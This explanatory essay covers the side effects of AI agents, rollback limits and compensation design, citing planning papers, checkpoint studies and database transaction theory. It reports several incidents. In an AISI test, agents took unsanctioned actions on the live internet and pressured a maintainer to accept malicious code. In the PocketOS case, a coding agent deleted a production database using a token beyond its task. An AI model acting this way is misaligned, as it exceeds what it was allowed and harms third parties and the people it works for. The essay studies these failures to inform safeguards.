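A patient who has given up her minibus seat may still be able to afford a taxi to the clinic, in which case she has lost the way she had arranged to get there but not the ability to get there. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions of both kinds of loss. The paper uses classical planning, where a state is a list of facts that are true or false and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes certain facts true.

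Let $s_0$ be the state before the agent acts and $s_\pi$ the state after it has carried out its plan $\pi$. The plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal from $s_0$, using its own actions, but cannot achieve it from $s_\pi$. It has a *policy side effect* if a particular way of achieving the goal worked from $s_0$ and no longer works from $s_\pi$. Someone who loses a goal also loses every plan for reaching it, but can lose a plan and keep the goal. To score a plan, the designer lists the goals that others might have in a set $H$ and gives each a weight:

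$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i)\,\in\, H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot achieve } G \text{ from } s_\pi\,\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if agent $i$ can no longer achieve goal $G$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the weights are the probabilities that each agent and goal will come next, the plan with the lowest score is most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable.

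In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory through a forest and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the animals can no longer achieve any of these three goals, for a score of 3. But the truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans the right ones scores 1. The beaver can then reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, although the raccoon needs a new plan because oil still blocks its original route. Oil does not stop the truck, so a guarantee about only the truck's position could hold in both cases.

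To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one that existing planning software can solve. After the agent has achieved its own goal, the software checks each goal in $H$ and adds the goal's weight to the plan's total if the other agent can't achieve it from that point. The plan with the lowest total is therefore the one with the lowest score. For goal side effects, the software has to save a copy of the final state, let one agent try to reach its goal, reset the state and repeat this for the next. Klassen and colleagues prove that the translation gives the right answer.

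The tests covered 12 problems: the forest and variations on standard planning tasks. Ordinary plans made at least one of the other agents' goals unachievable in five problems and stopped at least one of those agents' plans from working in all 12. Plans that minimised goal side effects kept every listed goal achievable except one in the forest. Minimising policy side effects reduced the number of plans that stopped working in eight problems and left it unchanged in the other four.

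The researchers also tried changing as few facts as possible, which is close to returning the world to its earlier state. The result can be closer to the original state and still be worse for somebody else. In the forest, this approach reduced unintended changes from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In another problem, it cut unintended changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

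Planning that preserved others' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, plus the time for the translation, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Tripling the number of objects in one problem by adding irrelevant duplicates raised the translation time from about 1 second to about 50, although Klassen and colleagues expect that a better implementation could reduce this. Their method also models others as acting only after the agent has finished, and covers only the goals they might pursue immediately afterwards.

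### Bystanders who act at the same time

Small simulated worlds are good for showing that a failure is possible and why it happens. In the kitchen, the allergy certainly made the difference, because the researchers built everything else. But they also chose the allergy, so we can't infer from the results how often an agent harms the people around it. More recent studies generate many environments automatically or use language models.

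In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, its user and a bystander in the same grid. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, or control over her surroundings, without assuming any particular goal for her. Empowerment is the number of bits of information that her next few moves provide about the state that follows. If she is equally likely to make any of four moves and each leads to a different state, her empowerment is 2 bits. If a box blocks her and all four moves lead to the same state, it is zero.

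Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to help the user, then checked whether the bystander had less control than with an assistant that moved at random. They divided 400 generated layouts among four types of assistant and tested each type with two ways of helping. Depending on the combination, the bystander had less control in 27 to 96% of cases. Both extremes came from the layouts where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure there was 96% when the assistant tried to infer the user's goal and 27% when it tried to increase the user's control. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

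These percentages depend on the baseline used for comparison. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left her there. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have freed her, though she had lost nothing compared with the initial state. Empowerment also counts control that a person may not want, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out. In another test, an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's control left the bystander better off in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed her, but the user earned significantly less. The bystander could move while the assistant was working, but she planned her route in a fixed way and did not learn to expect interference, so she could not rearrange her life around a temporary state the way the clinic's patients did.

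Language-model agents can harm third parties by helping each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared software project. Some of the files also mattered to an absent third team. On tasks where the obvious change would break the absent team's software, 43.7% of the favours that agents did for each other broke it, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate was at most 1.4% for one of the four models and between 25% and 75% for the other three. For one of those three, a penalty for harming the absent team lowered the rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours. Telling the agents afterwards which change had broken the software lowered the rate to 20.7% without making them less helpful.

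Choudhury and colleagues counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and reverting the favour made them pass again. By that definition, reverting the favour always fixes the harm that the tests detect. The absent team takes no actions in the experiment, so nobody can rely on the broken software before the favour is reverted. If the software were the clinic's booking page, reverting the favour would not bring back a patient who had found the page broken and gone elsewhere.

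### A maintainer under pressure

In July 2026, agents in a security test affected people who had no part in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given the agents a security challenge on simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off some of the models' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and pressured a person who maintains the project to accept it. The maintainer refused.

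AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It later worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had interacted with. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. It also says that the unusual test conditions contributed to the behaviour, and that it does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

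AISI can restart a simulated network, but the maintainer was outside the simulation. The agents' activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, so the reset could not undo the maintainer's involvement or restore the time it took. By refusing the code, the maintainer also kept other people from relying on it, which would have been a much larger problem. If the maintainer had accepted it, people could have installed it before anyone noticed, and deleting it from the project would not have removed it from their computers.

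## Checking for changes the agent cannot observe

An agent may be unable to observe some of the variables in its own model, just as the maintainers of a public software project cannot see most of the computers on which people have installed it. This differs from the clinic's case, where the model left out the minibus seats, so the supplier had promised nothing about them. Here the designer knows that a variable matters and includes it in the model, so the guarantee covers it. But because the agent cannot read the variable, it may report a return to the safe state that did not happen.

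### Partial observability and belief states

Suppose the clinic sends appointment reminders through a text-message company. When the agent books an appointment, it submits a reminder to the company's server, which is set to text the patient the evening before. The designer adds a variable, $q$, to the model state. It equals 1 if the server is holding a reminder for an appointment that no longer exists and 0 otherwise, and the safe set contains only states with $q = 0$. The agent can submit and cancel reminders, but it cannot read $q$ because the company does not provide a list of pending reminders.

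An environment is *partially observable* if the agent's observations do not always show which state it is in. The standard model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which adds observations to an MDP. When action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the agent receives observation $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid s', a)$. Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent works from a *belief state*, $b$, which gives the probability of each state in light of everything the agent has done and observed. After each step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

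$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o\mid s',a)\ \sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)} .$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor $Z$ then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers that of the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This belief is about the current state, whereas β in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition is about the transition probabilities, and an agent can be uncertain about both.

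The agent in this setting can report only the probability that the system is in the safe set, while $B_{s_0}$ in the definition of δ-safety depends on the system's actual state. Suppose the supplier got 0.99 by counting the excursions that the agent reported as successful. If 2% of those left a wrong reminder on the server, the actual probability of return is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97, and the supplier's figure is false. For the minibus seats, the figure was true but measured something else. The repair also differs, because the agent can check $q$ without any change to the model if the text-message company starts to list waiting reminders.

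### Copies, queued jobs and delayed effects

On Tuesday morning, a clinic's agent moves a patient's appointment from Thursday to Friday, and at noon the manager presses "restore". The calendar, the folder permissions and the agent's message queue return to the safe set, and the agent correctly reports this. But a doctor's phone downloaded the Friday appointment before losing its connection, and still shows it. The text-message company is holding a reminder for the Friday appointment. The patient's insurer received the change and will withdraw approval for Thursday's treatment when it processes the day's changes at midnight.

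A check at noon could find the copy on the phone and the queued reminder if it had access to both systems. But it might find nothing wrong at the insurer, because the approval is valid for another twelve hours. The same check on Wednesday morning would find the problem, so the result depends on when the check is run as well as which systems it covers.

A leftover copy can also undo the return. When the phone reconnects, its calendar app may upload the Friday appointment as a new change. The clinic's calendar then leaves the safe set even though the agent has done nothing more. $B_{s_0}$ still equals 1 for that excursion, because it depends only on whether the system ever returned.

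Agents with long-term memory can miss lasting changes in their own records. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of such systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) find that deletion usually edits a single index or object. A summary the agent wrote earlier can still contain the deleted fact. The agent could confirm that the record is gone, correctly report the deletion, and still use the fact the next day.

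### What a passed check is worth

Suppose 2% of excursions leave a hidden effect, and a check after each return detects 70% of these effects and never raises a false alarm. Over 10,000 excursions, about a year's work for the clinic's agent, the expected results are:

| | Hidden effect | No hidden effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 60 | 9,800 | 9,860 |
| Check raises an alarm | 140 | 0 | 140 |

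Of the 9,860 excursions that pass, 60 have a hidden effect, which is about 0.6%. This is the belief update in its simplest form. If $p$ is the probability of a hidden effect before the check and $d$ is the detection rate, then

$$\Pr[\text{hidden effect} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.014} \approx 0.006 .$$

A pass therefore cuts the risk by a factor of more than three, though the check still misses 60 effects a year, slightly more than one a week. If the effect is in a system that the check does not read, $d$ is zero and the probability stays at 2%, but the manager sees the same result on the screen.

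Real effects will probably occur both in systems the check reads and in systems it does not. If half occur in each, the check detects 35% overall, and a pass lowers the probability only from 2% to about 1.3%. A tester who measures the detection rate by planting errors is unlikely to notice the lower rate, because she will plant them in systems she knows about. The 2% is also hard to establish. A clinic that counted 140 alarms a year could divide by 0.7 to estimate a total of 200 effects, but this estimate would omit effects in systems that nobody reads.

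Running the check twice helps if its misses are random. An effect then goes undetected only if both runs miss it, so 18 remain instead of 60, and passing both checks lowers the probability to about 0.2%. If the check misses the same effects every time, perhaps because it doesn't cover phones, repeating it doesn't help. The clinic would do better with a different check, such as asking a sample of patients when they think their appointments are.

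False alarms make an alarm less informative, though they hardly change the meaning of a pass. If the check also raised an alarm after 5% of clean excursions, 490 of the year's 630 alarms would be false, and staff might stop investigating alarms.

### The recovery boundary

The *recovery boundary* separates what a reset or rollback restores from what it leaves unchanged. When an agent runs on a language model, a reset or rollback can restore only part of the agent's own state. Many such agents save *checkpoints*, which are copies of selected parts of that state, and can return to one after an error. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when they do.

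Their model divides the agent system into components that change independently, such as the conversation with the user, the files the agent is editing and a tool that is running. A checkpoint covers some set of components, $K$. Components outside $K$ are still part of the agent system. Beyond that system lies the outside world, which includes mailboxes, payment systems, other companies' databases and the lasting effects of the agent's earlier actions. After a rollback, the agent resumes from

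$$\Big(\ \underbrace{(s_i)_{i \in K}}_{\text{restored from the checkpoint}},\ \ \underbrace{(\rho_j)_{j \notin K}}_{\text{other components}},\ \ \underbrace{w_{\text{now}}}_{\text{outside world}}\ \Big).$$

A rollback returns each component $i$ in $K$ to its saved state $s_i$. Every other component $j$ is in some state $\rho_j$, which may be newer than the checkpoint if the component kept running, or older if it crashed and restarted from scratch. The outside world stays as it is at the moment of the rollback, even if $K$ includes every component of the agent.

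The parts of this combination may never have existed together, even if each one is a faithful copy or an accurate current state. Wu and colleagues describe five ways this can go wrong. The clinic examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | A component outside $K$ does not match those inside it | The agent's notes record that the calendar has no double bookings, but the rollback has brought back an earlier calendar |
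| Inconsistent checkpoint | The saved components come from different moments | The saved queue holds a notice about a move that the saved calendar does not show |
| External mismatch | The saved state relies on a fact about the outside world that has changed | The restored staff list includes a doctor who has left |
| Different result on replay | The agent repeats a step and gets a different result, but keeps a decision based on the earlier one | The agent chooses a stand-in again and picks someone other than the doctor the manager approved |
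| Unrecorded external effect | An effect persists outside, but the agent has lost its record of causing it | The text-message company holds a reminder that the agent no longer knows it requested |

The last row shows how a rollback can *create* a hidden variable. Before the rollback, the agent's records showed that it had requested the reminder, so the agent could have cancelled it. The rollback restored the agent's memory, and with it the agent's belief state, to a time before the request, but left the reminder on the server.

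Replay can also weaken a check. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent runs a random sample of tests on new software, finds a defect and crashes before saving the result. After the rollback it draws another sample, which misses the defect, and releases the software. The same could happen with the clinic's check. If each run independently catches a hidden effect 70% of the time, the effect has a 30% chance of passing a single run. If the agent can roll back and rerun the check after every alarm, the chance that the effect passes at least once in three attempts rises to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. A pass obtained this way leaves a 1.3% probability of a hidden effect instead of 0.6%.

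### Failures after a correct rollback

To find out how often these failures occur, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two sets of agent benchmarks under each of five agent frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions. Of the tasks, 241 involved working at a command line, and the rest involved operating systems, databases or a simulated household. In each execution, they let the agent finish, picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and repeated the relevant later steps. The table gives the share of executions with at least one failure of each type.

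| Framework | Main contents of a checkpoint | Incomplete internal state | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Different on replay | Unrecorded external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and progress | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Conversation and progress | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Project files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
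| E2B | All files and memory of an isolated machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B's boundary covers the agent's whole working environment, and both kinds of internal failure disappeared. Failures involving the outside world remained, and in half the executions the agent still got a different result when it repeated its steps. A designer can therefore improve safety considerably by extending the boundary, but only as far as the designer's control reaches.

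The frameworks save checkpoints at different moments, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. CrewAI had no external mismatches because it saved its checkpoints at the start of a task, before anything depended on the outside world. The percentages also don't measure harm, because Wu and colleagues counted a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Many of these failures might have only wasted a few minutes of somebody's time. However, Wu and colleagues checked a sample of 30 failures by hand and confirmed that an attacker could exploit all of them.

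The 2% figure for unrecorded external effects is probably too low for an agent like the clinic's. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the fact that most of the benchmark tasks stay on one machine, but the clinic's agent sends a notice in 30 of its 40 daily excursions.

They therefore tested external actions separately, in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the step that recorded it, then restored the latest checkpoint. After such an interruption, an agent that acts first can repeat the action, while one that records first can skip an action that never took place. Acting first failed in 90 workflows and recording first in 93. These results show that neither order prevents these failures, but they do not indicate how often a real agent would fail, because the interruption always came at the worst moment.

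Words can also change their meaning in a rollback. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 uses of expressions like "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times) in the agents' saved states. If an agent notes at ten o'clock that a doctor "is free now" and reads the note at noon after a restore, it becomes a claim about noon. Writing down the actual time would prevent this.

### Repeated requests that look new

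Online services have long had to deal with programs that crash and try again. A common defence is to attach an identifier to each request. If a bank receives two payment requests with the same identifier, it makes one payment and ignores the repeat. This lets a program with no memory of the first request send another without causing harm.

The defence assumes that the program will send the same request again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language-model agent writes a new request after a restore, and may word it slightly differently or generate another identifier. The bank then has no reason to treat the request as a repeat. Setting the model to always choose its most probable output does not solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

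Zheng and colleagues tested a coding agent with a simulated bank that checked for duplicate identifiers. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials in which they restored it to a checkpoint before the payment, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. This is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicate payments in this set-up. However, ten trials with one model leave the rate of duplicate payments after a restore uncertain, and it could plausibly be as low as 70% even in this set-up.

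The agent's restored memory can also contain an approval that the agent has already used. In the same study, a simulated service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted the used approval again in both trials. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it. The rollback did not erase this list because the list was outside the agent's recovery boundary.

Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated or leftover effects from 12 major agent frameworks, and found that none ensures that a call to an outside service happens exactly once. They propose comparing each new request with a record of earlier ones, but have not yet built this check.

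Little research on persistent agents deals with undoing changes. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with how an agent retrieves stored information and only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only revert a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues report that undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, is rarer still. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census, and a count of papers is weak evidence about commercial products.

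### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent temporarily wiped out a company's data because it was mistaken about a variable it had not checked. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records, and it kept its database with a cloud provider, Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

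According to Crane, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. When a login credential did not match, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane says he had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

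Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply. According to that reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had neither checked whether the live system used the same volume nor read Railway's documentation. A language model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives a compatible account in which the agent took the deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He adds that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between staging and live systems.

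The agent could have looked up the scope of the deletion. Suppose it had believed that deleting live data was irreversible and had been 95% sure that only staging used the volume. A rule that required a 0.99 probability of return under the agent's belief would have stopped it from deleting anything until it had found out more. The same rule would have allowed the deletion if the agent had been 99.9% sure and wrong. Because the rule doesn't protect against overconfidence, a designer would also have to test how often such beliefs turn out to be true.

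Railway kept the backups that should have made the deletion reversible on the volume itself, Crane writes, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume would delete them. The newest backup he could find was three months old, and he restored from that. He had good reason to think the rest was gone. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's volume, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent.

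The data still existed. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable in the UI". The agent had wrongly believed that the live data was safe, and Crane then wrongly believed that it was lost, because both relied on what they could see. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Deletions through Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay, which Railway later extended to deletions through its programming interface.

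Judged by the database alone, the return succeeded in about three days, but the day after the deletion was a Saturday, and Crane describes customers arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. He spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer clients had disappeared from the restored database while the payment company Stripe kept billing them, and he expected fixing the mismatch to take weeks. He wrote this before Railway recovered the database. The recovery may have shortened the work, but it would also have added some, because the recovered database lacked any bookings the businesses took over the weekend.

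## Choosing safeguards for harms no return can undo

Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to notice a mistaken deletion before the data is gone. When returning to a safe state can't undo a harm, the designer needs either a safeguard like this one, which works before the harm is final, or a way to make up for the harm afterwards. The five main options are to forbid the action, delay its effect, ask a person first, limit its size, or plan *compensation*. Compensation is an action that makes up for an earlier effect without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction.

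| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the action | Every harm from that action | Everything useful the action did | The same harm happens by another route, or staff switch the rule off |
| Hold the effect back | Mistakes that somebody notices during the delay | Useful effects arrive late | Mistakes surface after release, or people act on old information |
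| Ask a person | Mistakes that the person can recognise | The person's time | The person approves requests that are plainly wrong |
| Limit the size | Large harms from one mistake | Bulk work takes longer | Many small harms add up |
| Plan compensation | Part of the loss, after the harm | Money and effort | The system records a settlement, but the person is still worse off |

### Real actions and the output-commit rule

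Database designers faced the same choice long before AI agents did. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database either completes or cancels as a whole, and engineers call its completion a *commit*. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, never need undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones the system can undo and must undo if it cancels the transaction. Real actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave two more examples of real actions, drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

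Gray illustrates the difference with a Greek myth. Theseus unwound a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur and followed the string back out. The string was a log that let him undo his entry, but following it did not revive the Minotaur. The trip would still have fully satisfied a guarantee that Theseus could return.

Under Gray's rule, the system carries out a real action only after the commit. Until then, it only writes the intended action in a log. It also numbers these actions so that it can discard duplicates if a crash interrupts the work. Designers of systems that recover by rolling back to a checkpoint follow a related *output-commit* rule. They let a message leave the system only when the system will never need to roll back to a point before it sent that message.

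The clinic's restore button breaks this rule because the agent sends notices all day, and the manager can still roll the calendar back to the morning, before any of them went out. To follow the rule, the clinic could hold each notice in the queue until the manager accepted the change that prompted it, then update the saved configuration to include that change so that no later restore could reverse it. If the 30 mistaken cancellation notices had still been in the queue when the manager noticed them at noon, no patient would have given up a minibus seat or agreed to work.

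In its original form, the rule protects against crashes. If a transaction containing a wrong cancellation commits normally, the system will send the cancellation. The clinic gets protection against the agent's bad judgement only if it makes the manager's acceptance part of the commit.

Holding back also fails when the agent needs a reply before it can continue. The clinic's agent can't get an answer about a chemotherapy session without sending the search, which discloses what it typed. The clinic would have to forbid such searches or remove the patient's details from them.

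### The value of waiting

A delay is useful only if somebody might learn something before it ends. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when developing a natural area is irreversible, the prospect of better information is a reason to wait, even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result.

Suppose an action gains 10 but has a 20% chance of also causing a loss of 30, and waiting costs 1. The average results are:

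$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act now:}\quad & 10 - 0.2\times 30 = 4\\
\text{wait, and learn whether the harm would occur:}\quad & 0.8\times 10 - 1 = 7\\
\text{wait, and learn nothing:}\quad & 4 - 1 = 3
\end{aligned}
$$

If waiting reveals whether the action is harmful, the agent gives it up in the 20% of cases where it is and gains 10 in the rest. Otherwise, the agent faces the same gamble and has lost 1 by waiting.

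Most waits fall between these extremes. If waiting reveals an impending harm with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm, it is worth $3 + 4d$. Acting now is worth 4, so waiting is better when $d$ is above 0.25. For example, waiting for a check that detects 70% of impending harms is worth 5.8.

The reason to wait is much weaker when an action is reversible. Suppose somebody would notice the harm at once and could cancel the whole action, including its gain, at a loss of 2. Acting now would then be worth $0.8\times 10 - 0.2\times 2 = 7.6$, which is more than waiting would be worth even if it were fully informative.

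The cost of waiting usually grows with time, while the chance of learning something new shrinks. Suppose each hour costs 1 and gives a 50% chance of revealing a harm that nobody has noticed so far. Compared with acting now, a wait of $t$ hours adds

$$4\,(1-0.5^{\,t}) - t .$$

Waiting either one or two hours adds 1. Waiting three hours adds 0.5, and waiting four leaves the clinic worse off than not waiting.

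Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the agent moves a patient's appointment from three o'clock to one and the clinic holds the notice for two hours, the patient may read it after the doctor has gone. The notice was correct, so checking for incorrect messages would not reveal the problem. The clinic could avoid this by matching the delay to the deadline, perhaps holding notices about next week's appointments for two hours and sending notices about this afternoon's immediately.

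### Compensation and sagas

Once a transaction has committed, Gray writes, the only way to alter its effects is to run another one. An employer that has underpaid somebody, for example, makes a second payment. Accountants have long corrected errors this way, by adding a new entry and never altering an old one. The books then show both the error and the correction, whereas the clinic's restore can erase the record of what the agent did.

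Compensation becomes necessary when a task involves several organisations. In Gray's example, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel, and then the customer cancels. Each booking is already a completed transaction with another company, so the travel agent can't undo it alone and has to ask that company to cancel it. Gray proposes that the system store a compensating action with each step as it carries out the step. For some steps, that action might just be a message asking a human for help.

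Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, develop this idea for long transactions, which hold on to database records and so delay shorter ones. A *saga* is a long transaction split into a sequence of smaller ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, between which other users' transactions can run. Each step has a compensating transaction, $C_1, C_2$ and so on. If the saga fails after step $j$, the system carries out

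$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1 .$$

Other users can see the result of $T_1$ before the saga ends, so they can act on it, as the four people who booked the clinic's freed appointments did.

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain that compensation leaves the database in a consistent state, but not necessarily the state that would have resulted if the original transaction had never happened. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to give a refund or store credit. No general procedure can make these choices, because they depend on the shop's policy.

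An agent can easily compensate for some changes without disturbing anybody else. If the agent reserves five vaccine doses and a nurse then uses two others, the agent can cancel its reservation by adding five to the current stock. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. If the agent restored the morning's number instead, the stock count would no longer reflect the two doses the nurse used. Gray notes that nobody knew how far the method could extend, and it does not cover two people who want the same appointment.

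For the six patients who could no longer attend, the clinic could pay for three taxis and offer three evening appointments. This requires a list of everyone the agent notified, a budget, and someone to make the calls while a taxi can still get there in time. The clinic should ask the patients whether the help worked, because its software would record a taxi voucher as issued even if it arrived after the appointment. If an employer has learned of a diagnosis, payment can't undo that, though it may help with the consequences. Compensation can also disclose more, for example if the clinic sends an apology that mentions the diagnosis to an email account the patient shares with a relative.

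### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* applies these database ideas to language-model agents whose users change instructions partway through a task. It sorts every action into one of four classes by what it would take to undo the action if it conflicted with the new instructions.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file, fetching a web page | None |
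| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file | The cost of the inverse |
| Compensable | Has no inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | An unavoidable cost |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new instructions |

The name of the top class is misleading. Engineers usually call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that test, even though the first deletion changes the system.

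The last column follows directly from the definitions, as stated in the paper's proof. In practice, a better planner cannot reduce these harms once the agent has acted, but the designer can reduce them beforehand by giving the agent different tools, such as a booking service that accepts cancellations, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

When new instructions arrive, the proposed method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can from there on, and makes a new plan. The main experiment compared this method with six other ways of handling changed instructions, in 1,008 runs using the language model DeepSeek-V3. The agent planned an event, arranged a trip or prepared a report in 12 to 15 steps. A second language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

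The method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that compensated for every step and started over. Their quality scores, 3.07 and 3.17 respectively, were statistically indistinguishable. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, and one that ignored the change in instructions scored 1.99.

The timing of the change explains much of the ratio. In the main experiment, the new instructions arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was usually only one step to discard. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the language model, the change came after all such actions. There, the method discarded 2.10 steps and the restart discarded 7.67, a ratio of less than four. Although it discarded fewer steps, the method processed about 17% more text than the restart, counting the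 compatibility checks and the scoring.

All the tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled each one with its class in advance. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent can use correct labels, but not whether anyone can supply them for real tools. A simulated recipient never acts on an email before the correction arrives, whereas at the clinic the harm from a mistaken cancellation notice depends on how soon the correction follows. Reading a web page gets the safest label even when the request discloses an illness. A label for the tool alone can't account for the timing of a correction or the content of a request. *Revisable by Design* leaves tests on live services to future work.

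### Blocking actions by a reversibility score

A designer can also use a reversibility rating to decide which actions to forbid. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. A person first lists the ways to undo each tool's effects and gives each way a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 to express confidence in that entry. An exact inverse scores $w$. A conditional inverse scores $w$ while its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation that leaves a fraction $\ell$ of the loss scores $w(1-\ell)$. Using something up irreversibly and any external side effect both score 0.

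A sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u\in\pi}\ \phi(u).$$

In the experiments, the system blocked anything that scored below 0.80. Because a sequence is scored by its lowest-scoring step, one irreversible step is enough to stop it, but the score does not account for accumulated risk. A sequence of ten steps that each score 0.81 would pass, even though the chance of recovering from all ten would be only about 12% if the scores were independent probabilities of recovery.

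Kang and colleagues tested the system with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Retail reward fell for five of the six models, and for gpt-oss-120B it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The system often blocked returns and exchanges because they have external side effects, although customers can legitimately ask for both.

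The gains may come simply from blocking more changes. When Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses in the airline test, the system blocked nearly every change, because the airline list contained no exact inverses. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Kang and colleagues also did not measure how much harm the system prevented or run the proposed inverse sequences to see whether they worked. They acknowledge all of these limits.

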